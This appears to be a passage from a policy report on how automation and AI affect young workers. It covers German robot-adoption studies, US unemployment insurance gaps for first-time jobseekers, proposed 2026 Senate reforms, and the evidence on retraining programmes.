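Germany installed far more robots per worker than the United States did, and its social security records follow people from job to job. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used these records to compare 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. They used each area's 1994 mix of industries to predict how many robots it would get, so the prediction was high for districts that built cars. They based the predictions on robot purchases by the same industries in other rich countries, to rule out local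 booms as an explanation for the results.

Each robot in Germany eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but service firms in the same areas added about as many, so total employment did not fall. An earlier version of the study, *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), put the manufacturing loss at two jobs per robot, or roughly 275,000 in all.

The 2021 figures show who was missing from manufacturing in 2014. For every 100 jobs lost there, the change in each group was:

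| Group | Change in manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers of 1994, still at the same plant | +37 |
| Manufacturing workers of 1994, now at another plant | −54 |
| Young people who started work after 1994 | −53 |
| People who were out of work in 1994 | −19 |
| People from other sectors or regions | −11 |
| Total | −100 |

Workers who already had factory jobs account for only 17 of every 100 manufacturing jobs lost, because robots made them more likely to stay at their factory, though less likely to find work at another one. More than half of the loss fell on young people who had not yet started work. This split is approximate because the margins of error are wide. On the more cautious of the two kinds that Dauth and colleagues report, the total manufacturing loss could be zero.

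About three quarters of the extra employment at the original plant was in a different occupation, usually one with better pay and less routine. Over twenty years, the average manufacturing worker's earnings hardly changed. The 2017 version had concluded that these workers accepted lower wages in exchange for job security, but the later version does not support that for the average worker. Machine operators in heavily robotised industries did earn less over the two decades than those in lightly robotised ones, by a total of about 41% of one year's pay. People who had to leave their plant also earned less afterwards.

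The lasting cost to the young is less clear. Those who missed out on factory jobs took service jobs instead, and young people in areas with more robots were more likely to get a degree and less likely to do an apprenticeship. Dauth and colleagues think the long-run effect on the young could even be positive, but their study does not track young people's earnings.

Young men who already had a job also fared worse than older ones when automatic machines spread through West Germany in the 1980s. *Missing Routine Work* (Duncombe, 2024) compared occupations with more and less routine manual work. Having a welder's level of exposure rather than a locksmith's cut annual earnings by about 4% for men aged 25 to 30 and by about 1% for men aged 45 to 50. The youngest women showed no such loss, though many worked part-time, which makes their figures less reliable. Seniority helped older men while they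 kept their jobs, but Duncombe notes that older workers usually lose more when they have to change occupation.

### Why the plants kept their workers

Firing costs partly explain why automation can hurt young applicants more than existing workers. Suppose a robot takes over the work of a machine operator who costs €45,000 a year and has five years left until retirement. If the plant moves him to quality control, where he produces €35,000 of value a year, it loses €10,000 a year, or €50,000 by the time he retires. If dismissing him would cost €60,000 in severance, notice and legal fees, the plant is better off keeping him. It has no such reason to hire a 20-year-old for the quality control job at the same wage, because turning away an applicant costs nothing.

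Works councils, which employees elect to represent them inside a firm, also have a say in how German plants reorganise work. They can agree to depart from a collective wage agreement to avoid mass layoffs. A manager who wants to install robots therefore has to negotiate with people whose jobs are at stake, and giving workers new duties in the same plant is an obvious compromise. Robots can also make this easier, because a plant that produces more has other work to offer.

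Dauth and colleagues found no sign that strong protection for existing staff shifts more of the job losses to newcomers, though one would expect it to. In German regions with higher union membership, robots had twice as large an effect on keeping workers at their plants as in regions with lower membership, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. Young entrants bore roughly half of the loss in both kinds of region, so they lost fewer jobs in the more unionised ones.

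This result is suggestive at best. Regions with many union members also differ in other ways, and the estimates for entrants are too imprecise to rule out that they fared the same in regions with high and low membership. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that protecting incumbents always reduces jobs for beginners. Stronger unions may have pushed firms towards uses of robots that needed more people.

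### When robots helped young workers

*Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (Deng, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about young workers. It compares 116 German manufacturing plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with plants that had none. Total employment rose by about 5% at the plants with robots. Employment of workers aged 20 to 35 rose by 11% in the year the robots arrived and by 13% a year later, while older workers left more often than before.

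One explanation is that robots in German manufacturing displace young and old workers equally but create new tasks that favor the young. Displacement is equal because the amount of routine work varies greatly between occupations but hardly at all between young and old workers in the same occupation. The new tasks are operating, programming and maintaining the machines. Young workers learn such tasks faster, have more recent training, and give an employer more years to earn back the cost of teaching them.

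The two studies can both be right. Suppose a town has two factories. One buys robots, wins orders from the other and hires 10 extra young people, while the other loses business and hires 20 fewer. A study of the first factory finds that robots increase hiring of young people, and a study of the town finds 10 fewer jobs for them. Deng and colleagues explain the difference in much the same way, and in their data employment of young workers fell at the plants without robots.

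The town's total matters more for the question of who pays, since a young person can apply to either factory. The plant study also has weaknesses. Employment of young workers was already rising before the robots came, and a surge in orders could have led a plant both to buy robots and to hire people. The study follows plants for only a year or so after the robots arrive.

### What carries over to AI

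Cutting jobs by hiring fewer people is the pattern from earlier automation that applies best to AI. Payroll data also show it in AI-exposed jobs in the United States, where dismissal is easy, so German law cannot be the only cause. A hiring freeze also reduces the number of junior staff quickly, because junior workers have about seven employers in ten years and so stay with each for less than a year and a half on average.

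The earnings losses measured in the recession studies are a less certain guide to the effects of AI. Recessions end, and the graduates in those studies recovered partly by moving to better firms that had started hiring again. If AI permanently removes junior jobs from an occupation, graduates may find that every firm in it has made the same cut, and their earnings gap could last longer than ten years. But a recession reduces hiring almost everywhere, whereas a would-be programmer in a healthy economy can look for work in nursing or construction. Her loss then depends mostly on how much less the other occupation pays.

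As robots spread, young Germans could take new service jobs or study for longer. Nearly all of those jobs were in firms that serve other businesses, including information technology, cleaning and security firms. AI affects much of the office work in these firms. A degree led to jobs with fewer tasks that robots could do, but the occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones that graduates enter, so studying for longer may offer less protection.

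Speed matters for the same reason. Over twenty years, the average German region gained fewer than five robots per thousand workers. Robots also have a high fixed cost, so only large, productive plants find them worth buying, while a small office can subscribe to an AI service for a month and then cancel. Young Germans could see factory work shrinking and choose different training, but an American who started a four-year degree in the autumn of 2022 chose a college before ChatGPT existed and graduated in 2026.

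The German evidence may also give too hopeful a picture of new tasks. Young production workers there usually complete a formal three-year apprenticeship, which prepares them for complex work from the start. Deng and colleagues expect American beginners to be more replaceable, because they learn on the job and start with simple tasks. The same could happen in offices. A junior accountant used to pay for part of her training by doing routine bookkeeping the firm needed anyway. If software does the bookkeeping, the firm has to pay her while she learns, and she may leave for a competitor as soon as she is useful.

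## What does unemployment insurance give a worker at the start of a career?

American unemployment insurance (UI) pays little or nothing to most people who lose their first job within a few months of starting it, and nothing to people who have never had a job. In a 2022 government survey, 3% of unemployed people aged 16 to 24 who had worked in the previous year had received benefits since their last job, compared with 18% of those aged 25 to 54. A reform that Senate Democrats proposed in October 2026 would do much more for young workers who lose a job, but only one part of it, a weekly jobseeker's allowance, would reach those who never found one.

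### How a claim works

The details vary by state, but every claim goes through roughly the same steps, starting with whether the work counts. Employers pay unemployment insurance contributions for employees but not for independent contractors, so a year of driving for a delivery app usually earns no entitlement. Most jobs that students do for their own college don't count either.

The state adds up a claimant's wages over a base period, usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before the claim, according to NELP's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Monetary Eligibility Definitions*. This leaves out the quarter in which the person files and the one before it, so the latest three to six months of work don't count. Some states offer an alternative base period, which includes the most recently completed quarter, to people who don't qualify under the standard one.

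To qualify for benefits, workers in many states must have earned wages in more than one quarter. Alabama requires total base-period wages of at least one and a half times the wages in the highest-earning quarter, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). These rules are meant to exclude people who have worked only briefly.

The state then considers why the job ended. A layoff qualifies, but quitting without a reason the state accepts or being fired for misconduct does not. Some states deny benefits to people who left because of illness or a lack of child care, and some deny them to part-time workers. Claimants must also be able to work, available for work and looking for it.

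Unemployment insurance pays a share of a worker's past wages each week, up to a cap. Alabama pays roughly half the worker's average weekly wage in their two highest-paid quarters, up to $275. Weekly caps range from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington state (NELP 2026). Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, while Florida and Arkansas stop at 12.

### Two classmates

Suppose a student who did no paid work during college graduates in the spring of 2026 and starts a $55,000 job on 1 July. Her employer lays her off at the end of November, and she files for unemployment insurance in December.

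The last five completed quarters run from July 2025 to September 2026. The standard base period is the first four, July 2025 to June 2026, when she was a student or had just finished. None of the roughly $22,900 she has earned falls within it. An alternative base period, from October 2025 to September 2026, would include the $13,750 she earned over the summer, all in one quarter. Under a rule like Alabama's, she would need $20,625, and no one with wages in only one quarter can qualify, however high the salary.

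She would do better to wait until January, when an alternative base period would cover all of 2026, including the $9,167 she earned in October and November. Her total would then be 1.67 times her earnings in her best quarter, which is enough to qualify. In a state with only the standard base period, she would have to wait until April 2027, more than four months after her last day at work. If she was still out of work, she would then get $275 a week for 14 weeks at Alabama's rates, or $3,850.

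If the worker had held a café job in college, she would have received some unemployment benefits in December. Wages of $3,000 in each of the first two quarters of 2026 would have met Alabama's eligibility test, but the state would have based her benefit on those café wages. She would have received $115 a week, up to a total of $1,500.

Her classmate applied for the same kind of job in June and is still looking. He gets nothing in December, January or April, because he has no wages in his base period however long he waits. His unemployment doesn't raise any employer's taxes either, since states usually set a firm's UI tax partly by how many of its former workers claim benefits, and he has no former employer.

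### How many people get benefits

NELP's *Boosting Economic Resilience* reports, from Labor Department figures, that about 27% of unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance in 2024. The share was under 9% in Kentucky and nearly 59% in Minnesota. NELP, which campaigns for more generous benefits, calculates that 2.4 million more people would have received support if every state had matched Minnesota. At the end of February 2026, 1.85 million people were on state benefits and 7.57 million were unemployed, a ratio of about one in four.

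The number of people claiming benefits doesn't reliably rise with unemployment. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025, yet NELP found 12.8% fewer people on benefits there a year later. In Arkansas, Arizona and West Virginia, unemployment rose by half a point or more while the number of recipients fell by over 20%. Claims rose 27% in Virginia after the federal government cut its workforce. NELP attributes much of the difference to state rules. Some of it may arise because, when employers stop hiring without laying many people off, more people search for work but few of them qualify for benefits.

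The best figures by age come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023), which reports whether unemployed people had applied for benefits since their last job and whether they had received them. It covers only people who had worked in the previous twelve months.

| Unemployed people in 2022 | Applied | Received benefits |
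|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| Aged 25 to 54 | 31.3% | 17.9% |
| Aged 55 and over | 35.3% | 19.4% |
| Union contract in last job | 57.0% | 45.9% |
| No union contract in last job | 24.0% | 12.1% |

Young people seldom applied for unemployment insurance, and those who did were less likely to succeed (37.5%, against 57% of applicants aged 25 to 54). The gap in application rates matters more. If young people had applied as often as people aged 25 to 54, with no change in their success rate, about 12% of them would have received benefits. If they had matched that group's success rate but applied no more often, the share would have been 4.5%. The two gaps are linked, since 55% of non-applicants of all ages thought they were ineligible, and young people who think so are often right.

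The 3% is imprecise because the young group includes teenagers with summer jobs and had only an estimated 32,000 recipients nationwide. The survey's totals are also well below those in state records, perhaps because people under-report benefits, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the levels. Administrative data from one small state show a similar pattern. In May 2026, 575 of Rhode Island's 8,365 claimants (7%) were under 25, according to the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *Characteristics of the Insured Unemployed* (2026). By comparison, under-25s made up 26% of the unemployed people with recent work in the 2022 survey.

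UI works best for workers who already have some bargaining power. Workers with a union contract were nearly four times as likely to receive benefits as those without. Unions may help members claim, but union jobs also tend to last longer and are common in industries, such as manufacturing, where layoffs are familiar.

### Countries that pay people who have never worked

Denmark's voluntary unemployment insurance covers new graduates who have never had a job. A person who finishes a vocational or higher course of at least 18 months and joins an unemployment fund within two weeks can start drawing benefit a month later, at a reduced "graduate rate". Graduates have to look for work, as other claimants do. A young Dane who left school without a vocational qualification would not qualify this way, so the rule mainly protects people who have already completed training. In 2023 the government halved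 the longest period a graduate can claim, from two years to one.

Britain and New Zealand use means-tested allowances instead. Britain's Universal Credit doesn't depend on past contributions. People can usually claim it from the age of 18 if their household's income and savings are low enough and they agree to search for work. Their parents' income doesn't count. News Wire's *Jobseeker parental test starts today* (2026) reports that since 2 November 2026, most 18- and 19-year-olds who apply for New Zealand's Jobseeker benefit have had to show that their parents earn no more than NZ$67,225 a year between them, or that they can't reasonably rely on their parents. Two parents who each work about 27 hours a week on the minimum wage reach that limit. Officials expected about 4,300 young people to lose eligibility.

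A means test directs money to the poorest jobseekers but excludes those just above the cutoff. A graduate with a working partner may get nothing in Britain, and a young jobseeker whose parents are both part-time cleaners may get nothing in New Zealand. Governments can probably also cut these benefits more easily, because the recipients haven't yet paid for them. Denmark and New Zealand have both cut entitlements for young people in the past few years.

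### What benefits do to hardship and job search

Unemployment insurance (UI) clearly reduces hardship. In *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance*, Gruber (1997) compared American families in states and years with more and less generous benefits. Food spending fell by about 7% on average when the head of a household lost a job, and he estimated that it would have fallen by about 22% without UI. Those households were mostly older than today's entry-level workers. A 23-year-old who can move back in with her parents already has some insurance, but one with no savings and a lease in an expensive city is more exposed to a loss of income than the average household in the study.

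Benefits also make unemployment last longer. According to the St. Louis Fed, a state has to balance the help it gives against the risk that people search less or turn down offers. How much that risk matters depends on why people take longer to find work. *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (Chetty, 2008) attributes about 60% of the extra time to people who are short of cash and would otherwise have to take the first job available, and the rest to the weaker reward for working. People short of cash responded most to benefits, and new workers with student debt and little savings are likely to be among them.

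Extra time to search can help or hurt a graduate. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that much of the lasting loss from a bad start comes from beginning at a low-paying firm, so she may gain from holding out for a better one. But a longer search also takes time from the years when pay grows fastest. None of these studies shows which effect is larger for first-time job seekers, because that group has not had UI.

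The largest test of higher benefits came in 2020, when Congress added $600 a week to UI. Ganong, Greig and colleagues used bank records to follow recipients and found that the money had a large effect on their spending and a small one on how quickly they found work (*Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, 2024). The effect on job search could be larger in an ordinary year, when jobs are less scarce and fewer people fear infection. Still, the effect in 2020 was small even though many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned at work.

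Congress also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary, federally funded benefit that ran until September 2021. It covered people whom state schemes normally turn away, including the self-employed and those with too little work history, and is the closest the United States has come to covering entry-level workers. Applicants had to give a reason connected with the pandemic, such as losing a job they were about to start. A graduate whose offer was withdrawn could therefore claim, but one who had sent out a hundred applications and heard nothing could not, because they had not lost a particular job.

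The programme is also remembered for fraud, because applicants could at first certify their own eligibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* notes that the present Congress is paying particular attention to fraudulent overpayments from the pandemic schemes. Any new benefit for people without a wage record will face objections about fraud, because there is no payslip to check.

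### The 2026 proposals

The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) is a draft bill from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. It would set national minimum standards for state UI:

- States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits.
- The weekly payment would be at least 75% of average weekly earnings in the person's best quarter, up to the state's cap, and the cap could not be lower than two thirds of the state's average weekly wage.
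- States would have to count the most recently completed quarter, at least for people who fail on the older base period.
- People looking for part-time work could claim if they wanted at least 20 hours a week, or half their previous hours if that is less.

These rules would take effect by January 2028 at the latest. States could adopt them sooner.

The new base period alone doesn't help the graduate who files in December, because she still has wages in only one quarter. Whether she qualifies depends on the minimum earnings test. The draft's section on this test builds on a 2025 bill, described in Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). That bill would have made states cover anyone who earned at least $1,000 in their best quarter and $1,500 over the base period. Her $13,750 meets both thresholds. In a state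 with an average wage of $1,200 a week, where the cap would be at least $800, her weekly benefit would be $793. She could draw $20,625 over 26 weeks, whereas many states would now refuse her claim.

These standards don't help the classmate, so the important part for him is the jobseeker allowance, a separate federal payment. The 2025 version offered $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total, to people looking for work who had no UI or a smaller amount of it. Claimants had to be at least 19 or have finished high school, and the federal government would have paid the whole cost. New entrants were explicitly eligible, and NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* lists recent high school and college graduates among those it would help. OnLabor, a labour law blog, described the allowance in an earlier Wyden and Bennet plan as a way of making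 parts of the pandemic programme permanent. But the pandemic programme required a lost job or job offer, while the allowance would require only a job search.

Most of the publicity has gone to the extra weeks of benefits in a downturn. The federal and state governments together can now add 13 or 20 weeks when a state's job market is bad enough. The 2025 bill would have added 13 weeks once the three-month average unemployment rate, state or national, reached 5.5%, rising in steps to 52 weeks at 8.5%. It had a second trigger, a rise in the national rate of half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average in the previous year. The 2026 bill also ties longer benefits to unemployment, with 52 weeks available at 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

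Such triggers suit recessions but work poorly when employers stop hiring beginners. Atkinson and Yamco thought young people's losses in exposed jobs could have added 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate over more than three years. The second trigger requires a rise of 0.5 points within one year. Young people in those occupations could do very badly for a decade without setting off either trigger.

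The draft also includes a Transition Wages programme for workers who retrain after AI displaces them. Reports differ on how long support lasts. Blake describes up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call report of up to two years of income support and a pilot scheme for tuition. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the programme as help for displaced workers, so someone who has never had a job would be unlikely to qualify.

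| Rule or proposal | Graduate who lost her job, filing in December | Classmate who never got one |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules in a state like Alabama | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| New UI standards, with the 2025 earnings test | About $793 a week for 26 weeks | Nothing |
| Jobseeker allowance, on the 2025 terms | Nothing extra, because her UI is higher | $250 a week for 26 weeks |
| Extra weeks in a downturn | Only if unemployment is high or rises quickly | A longer allowance, on a similar condition |
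| Transition Wages | Support during retraining, if she can show that AI displaced her | Probably nothing |

The think tanks' proposals overlap with the bill. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before Wyden's draft, recommends higher and longer benefits, wider and more uniform eligibility, better incentives for employers, a claims process designed around workers, and better data. Higher and longer benefits don't help a person who doesn't qualify, and employers' incentives concern people they have employed. Of the five, only wider eligibility could matter to entry-level workers, and how much would depend on whether it lowered the earnings requirements or dropped them.

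Equitable Growth has gone further towards helping people outside the system, since it discusses the jobseeker's allowance as a remedy for them. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI's effects is no excuse for delay. That is persuasive for UI because the repairs would be useful in any recession. The think tank also accepts that UI has limits, and Monroe's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (2026) argues that sweeping displacement would need other policies as well. UI pays people while they look for their next job, but if a whole occupation has stopped hiring beginners, their prospects in it will be much the same after 26 weeks of benefits as at the start.

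### Cost, work incentives and state control

The allowance would cost about $7.9 billion a year if all 608,000 new entrants of November 2026 drew $250 a week and others took their place as they found work or ran out of weeks. Including the roughly 2.1 million re-entrants at the same rate would add nearly $28 billion. These figures are rough because not everyone would qualify or apply, while some people who aren't now looking for work would start looking, or say they had. Covering only first-time jobseekers would cost a fraction of the full amount, but the government would then have to justify giving nothing to a woman returning to work after five years of caring for a parent.

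The allowance's effect on work depends on the job the person could get. An accountancy graduate with a $55,000 offer would earn more than four times the allowance, so few would turn the offer down to keep it. A 19-year-old offered 30 hours a week at $10 an hour would earn $300 a week, only $50 more than the allowance, and so would have little financial reason to take the job. The 2025 bill let partially unemployed people claim too, which would reduce this problem if the payment fell gradually as earnings rose. A shorter allowance, or a smaller one for people living with their parents, would also weaken the disincentive but would give less protection. The 2020 evidence is reassuring about laid-off workers but is much less informative about teenagers deciding whether to take a first job.

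Conservatives also object that the bill would take decisions away from the states. It would work through the federal unemployment tax. Employers can claim a credit against that tax only if their state's law meets federal conditions, so a state could refuse the new standards, but its employers would then pay more federal tax. The argument for state control is that wages and living costs differ, and that state taxpayers should decide how generous to be. That is a good reason for payments to be lower in Mississippi than in Washington state, but a weaker defense of a system in which one unemployed person in eleven gets help in Kentucky and more than half do in Minnesota. Congress has also imposed federal standards before, including in the July 2025 budget act, which stopped states from making certain payments. The allowance would avoid most of this dispute because the federal government would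 fund it.

None of these proposals is likely to pass soon. Republicans control the Finance Committee, and Blake thinks the proposals have little chance without support from both parties.

### Should there be a separate programme for AI?

Wyden's bill mostly repairs general UI and adds an AI programme, while other lawmakers would start with AI. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a series of recent bills, many of them built around training for workers whose jobs disappear. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax the AI industry and put the money into a fund for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net.

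Supporters of such a programme have good arguments about money and need. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, praises Kelly's bill because the industry would pay for it and because it would come "before the disruption hits". A tax on AI companies with a visible purpose may also win over people who would never campaign to change the base period. The statements in favour come from the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers and Al Sharpton's National Action Network, a broader group than usually supports UI reform. Someone whose whole occupation is shrinking, unlike someone between two similar jobs, may need a year or two of support to train for new work.

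The main argument against extra benefits for workers displaced by AI is that officials would have to decide whose job loss AI caused. Economists with payroll records for millions of people disagree about how much of the fall in young people's employment is due to AI, so a caseworker with one file is unlikely to be able to tell why a particular worker was laid off. Suppose a marketing agency loses a client, buys an AI service and lays off two juniors in the same month. If workers displaced by AI get an extra 26 weeks of benefits, the juniors will blame the software, and the agency will agree unless that raises its own taxes. Two people with the same needs could get very different amounts because their employers filled in a form differently.

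Hiring freezes make this worse. The classmate can't name the firm that would have hired him, let alone prove why it didn't. A government could stop requiring proof and pay everyone who trained for an occupation exposed to AI, but an exposure score doesn't predict who will be out of work. Such a scheme would pay some computer science graduates who would have struggled anyway and leave out a school-leaver who lost a shop job to one of them.

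The Economic Policy Institute lists several difficulties with an AI-only programme, including eligibility, the resources it would need and the risk that Congress fails to renew it. This happened to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers hurt by imports, which had to stop taking new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress let its authorisation lapse.

It seems better to pay everyone who is out of work under the same rules for the first six months, whatever the cause, and to consider whether AI was responsible only when deciding who gets longer support for retraining. A mistake about the cause would then cost someone the longer support, not their whole income. Lawmakers could still raise the money from AI companies, as Wyden wants to do with a tax on data centres, because they can tax companies without deciding why any particular worker is unemployed. The case for longer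 support depends on whether retraining works.

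## Does retraining help displaced workers?

Some retraining helps displaced workers a good deal, but the kind American job centres usually pay for has not clearly raised earnings. Two careful studies of longer courses for workers who had lost jobs to imports reached opposite conclusions. The best results come from programmes that select their applicants, train them for one well-paid sector and work closely with employers there. Few people get this training, and its largest gains were in computing and office work, which are now among the fields most exposed to AI.

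### Short courses through public job centres

Most federally funded retraining runs through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), a 2014 law that replaced the similar Workforce Investment Act of 1998. Local job centres help people search for work and pay for some of them to take a course. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, put the cost at about $500 million a year for some 200,000 people, or $2,500 each. In records of 23 million completed periods of participation, they found that only about 5% included any formal training. The rest involved lighter help, such as job matching and careers advice.

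The strongest evidence on these courses comes from a randomised trial under the older law, reported in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. The research firm enrolled more than 35,000 people at job centres in 28 areas, mostly in 2012, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first could use everything on offer, including a paid course. The second could get one-to-one help from staff but no paid course for 15 months, and the third could use only the basic services open to everyone.

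The offer of a paid course made no significant difference to employment or earnings over the next 30 months. People with the offer tended to earn less while they studied, then caught up with the others but did not overtake them. Mathematica calls this evidence inconclusive because many people without the offer trained anyway. Half of those with the offer took a course, compared with 41% of those who had only staff help, so the offer led 9 more people in every 100 to train. If each of those nine had gained $4,000 a year, average earnings across all 100 would have risen by only $360, which a trial could easily miss.

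One-to-one help did better. People with access to it earned 7% more over three years than people with only the basic services, according to official earnings records, and 20% more over 30 months, according to a survey. Both figures are surprisingly large for a service that added an average of 27 minutes with an adviser. The 7% figure seems more reliable, since the records cover everyone in the trial and don't depend on memory. Even at 7%, the extra tax on higher earnings more than covered the cost of the service.

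Job-centre records make training look more successful than the trial does. Jacobs and Canedy find that over 75% of trainees earned more in real terms afterwards. But many people enrol just after a temporary drop in pay, when their earnings were about to recover anyway. For example, a cook who normally earns $7,000 a quarter might lose most of his shifts, earn $3,000, take a course and then return to $7,000. The records would show a $4,000 gain even if the course had done nothing. The records also leave out people who finished without finding work. Fewer than four in ten trainees moved to less routine work, and 27% of all participants went back to the occupation they had left.

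### Long courses after a trade layoff

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the lapsed programme for workers displaced by imports, paid for up to two years of training and made weekly payments to trainees after their unemployment insurance ran out. It is the closest American precedent for giving longer-term support to workers displaced by AI.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants in 26 states with similar manufacturing workers from the same areas who claimed unemployment insurance at the same time. All had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. Over four years, participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, against 6 weeks for the comparison group, and 51% gained a credential, against 21%. Yet in the fourth year they earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group.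 *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) quotes the evaluation's estimate that TAA left society worse off by $53,802 per participant.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found the opposite. The study followed about 300,000 workers and estimated that approval for retraining aid raised their earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, even though trainees gave up roughly $10,000 of pay while they studied. Labor Department investigators decided whether imports had caused each layoff, and some approved many more applications than others. Workers were assigned to investigators almost by chance, so Hyman could compare the later earnings of those assigned to lenient and strict ones. For example, suppose a lenient investigator approves 80 groups in 100 and a strict one approves 60, and the lenient one's workers earn $10,000 more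 on average over a decade. The 20 extra approvals per 100 must account for the difference, so approval is worth $50,000 to a worker.

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Many trainees in the 2012 study finished their courses and looked for work during the Great Recession, whereas most of the comparison workers had found jobs before it. Hyman's data cover 20 years of layoffs, in both strong and weak economies.

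Estimates of TAA's effect also depend on the comparison group. A laid-off machinist who gets a good job offer in the first month doesn't sign up for two years of training, so TAA tends to attract people whose prospects are worse in ways the data don't record. Comparing them with all unemployment insurance claimants makes the programme look bad. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, TAA raised employment and made no difference to earnings by the end of the study. They treat this as the most favourable reading, since the offer of TAA may itself affect who uses up their benefits.

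Hyman's method avoids the problem because an investigator's leniency is unrelated to a worker's prospects, which makes it the more convincing study of whether TAA helped. But it measures the effect on workers whose cases investigators might have decided differently, and other workers may have gained more or less.

Even on Hyman's figures, approved workers earned no more per year than the others by the tenth year. The gain faded only in states with short training, and Hyman suspects that the skills taught there went out of date. Two years of training and extended benefits cost the government about $50,000 per worker, roughly as much as the worker gained. Hyman estimates a return of between 0% and 9.1% a year and thinks the true figure is higher, partly because TAA may have kept some people off disability benefits.

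TAA also reached few of the workers it was meant to help. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but Leibenluft reports that from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, fewer than 50,000 of whom entered training.

### Training for one sector

Sector programmes prepare people for jobs in one field where local employers are short of staff. Community organisations run most of them. The programmes choose applicants who seem able to finish, teach them job skills and workplace habits, help them find work, and often stay in contact with the worker and employer afterwards.

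*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations covering eight programmes and 6,465 people. The gains below are averages over everyone offered a place, including those who dropped out.

| Evaluation | Training | Gain in earnings, year 2 | Gain, latest year measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | Up to 32 weeks, for computing, health care, manufacturing, transport or environmental work | 14% | 12% (year 6) |
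| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three providers | Up to about 20 weeks, for computer repair, health care offices, construction or manufacturing | 29% | Not followed further |
| Project Quest | One to three years at a community college, mainly for health care | None yet, as most were still studying | 15% (year 11) |
| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, for computing, business and finance | 39% | 34% (year 5) |

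Year Up is the sector programme closest to one for entry-level workers, because it takes people aged 18 to 24 with a high school diploma who are out of work and education. Comparable trials of other American youth schemes, such as the Job Corps, found earnings gains below 10%. Most of the lasting earnings gain from sector programmes came from better-paid jobs, since the employment rates of participants and the control group soon converged.

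The gains from retraining depend heavily on the target sector. One WorkAdvance provider, St. Nick's Alliance, trained people for pest control and environmental work and got many of them hired, but their earnings hardly rose because those jobs paid about the same as the ones they could have had anyway. Three more recent health programmes with six to eight months of training also produced no detectable earnings gain after three years. They barely increased the amount of training people received, and they aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did.

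Selection is the main reason to doubt that these results would hold for many more people. Applicants to WorkAdvance had to pass a drug test, read and do maths at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, and turn up to interviews. The researchers randomly assigned only those who passed, so the control group was just as able and the gains came from the programme. But the trials can't show what would have happened to those who failed. Employers may also value the screening itself. If a hospital hires a programme's graduates because the programme vouches for them, it may stop doing so once the programme takes everyone. Katz and colleagues leave open whether the model would work with looser entry rules.

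Expanding these programmes brings two other problems. A programme that places 50 people in a city's computing firms may hardly affect anyone else, but one that places 5,000 could push other applicants out. Katz and colleagues cite a randomised trial in France in which, where unemployment was high, help with job search benefited some young people partly by leaving others worse off. Good programmes are also expensive. Year Up's net cost was $23,135 per person, against benefits of $38,484 within five years. Giving a place to each of the 608,000 Americans looking for a first job in November 2026 would cost about $14 billion, 28 times what the government spends on WIOA courses. Each of them would also need an internship.

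### Training by the current employer

Employers know better than job centres which skills they will need next. Liberty Street Economics' *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), a New York Fed blog post about its regional business surveys, reports that most firms expecting to use AI within six months planned to retrain staff, and far fewer planned to change their headcount. A year later, the New York Fed's survey still found firms retraining workers. But nearly a quarter of such firms planning to use AI expected to hire fewer people, with the cuts concentrated in jobs that require a degree, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025).

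When German factories bought robots, they similarly moved existing workers to new tasks and hired fewer young people. Both surveys asked about plans and current practice, so they provide little evidence about whether retrained staff keep their jobs or earn more. This kind of training doesn't help people without an employer.

Employers also have a reason to train too little, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. Katz and colleagues think sector programmes work partly because they teach and certify skills that employers value but hesitate to pay for. That reluctance is also a good argument for some public funding of training.

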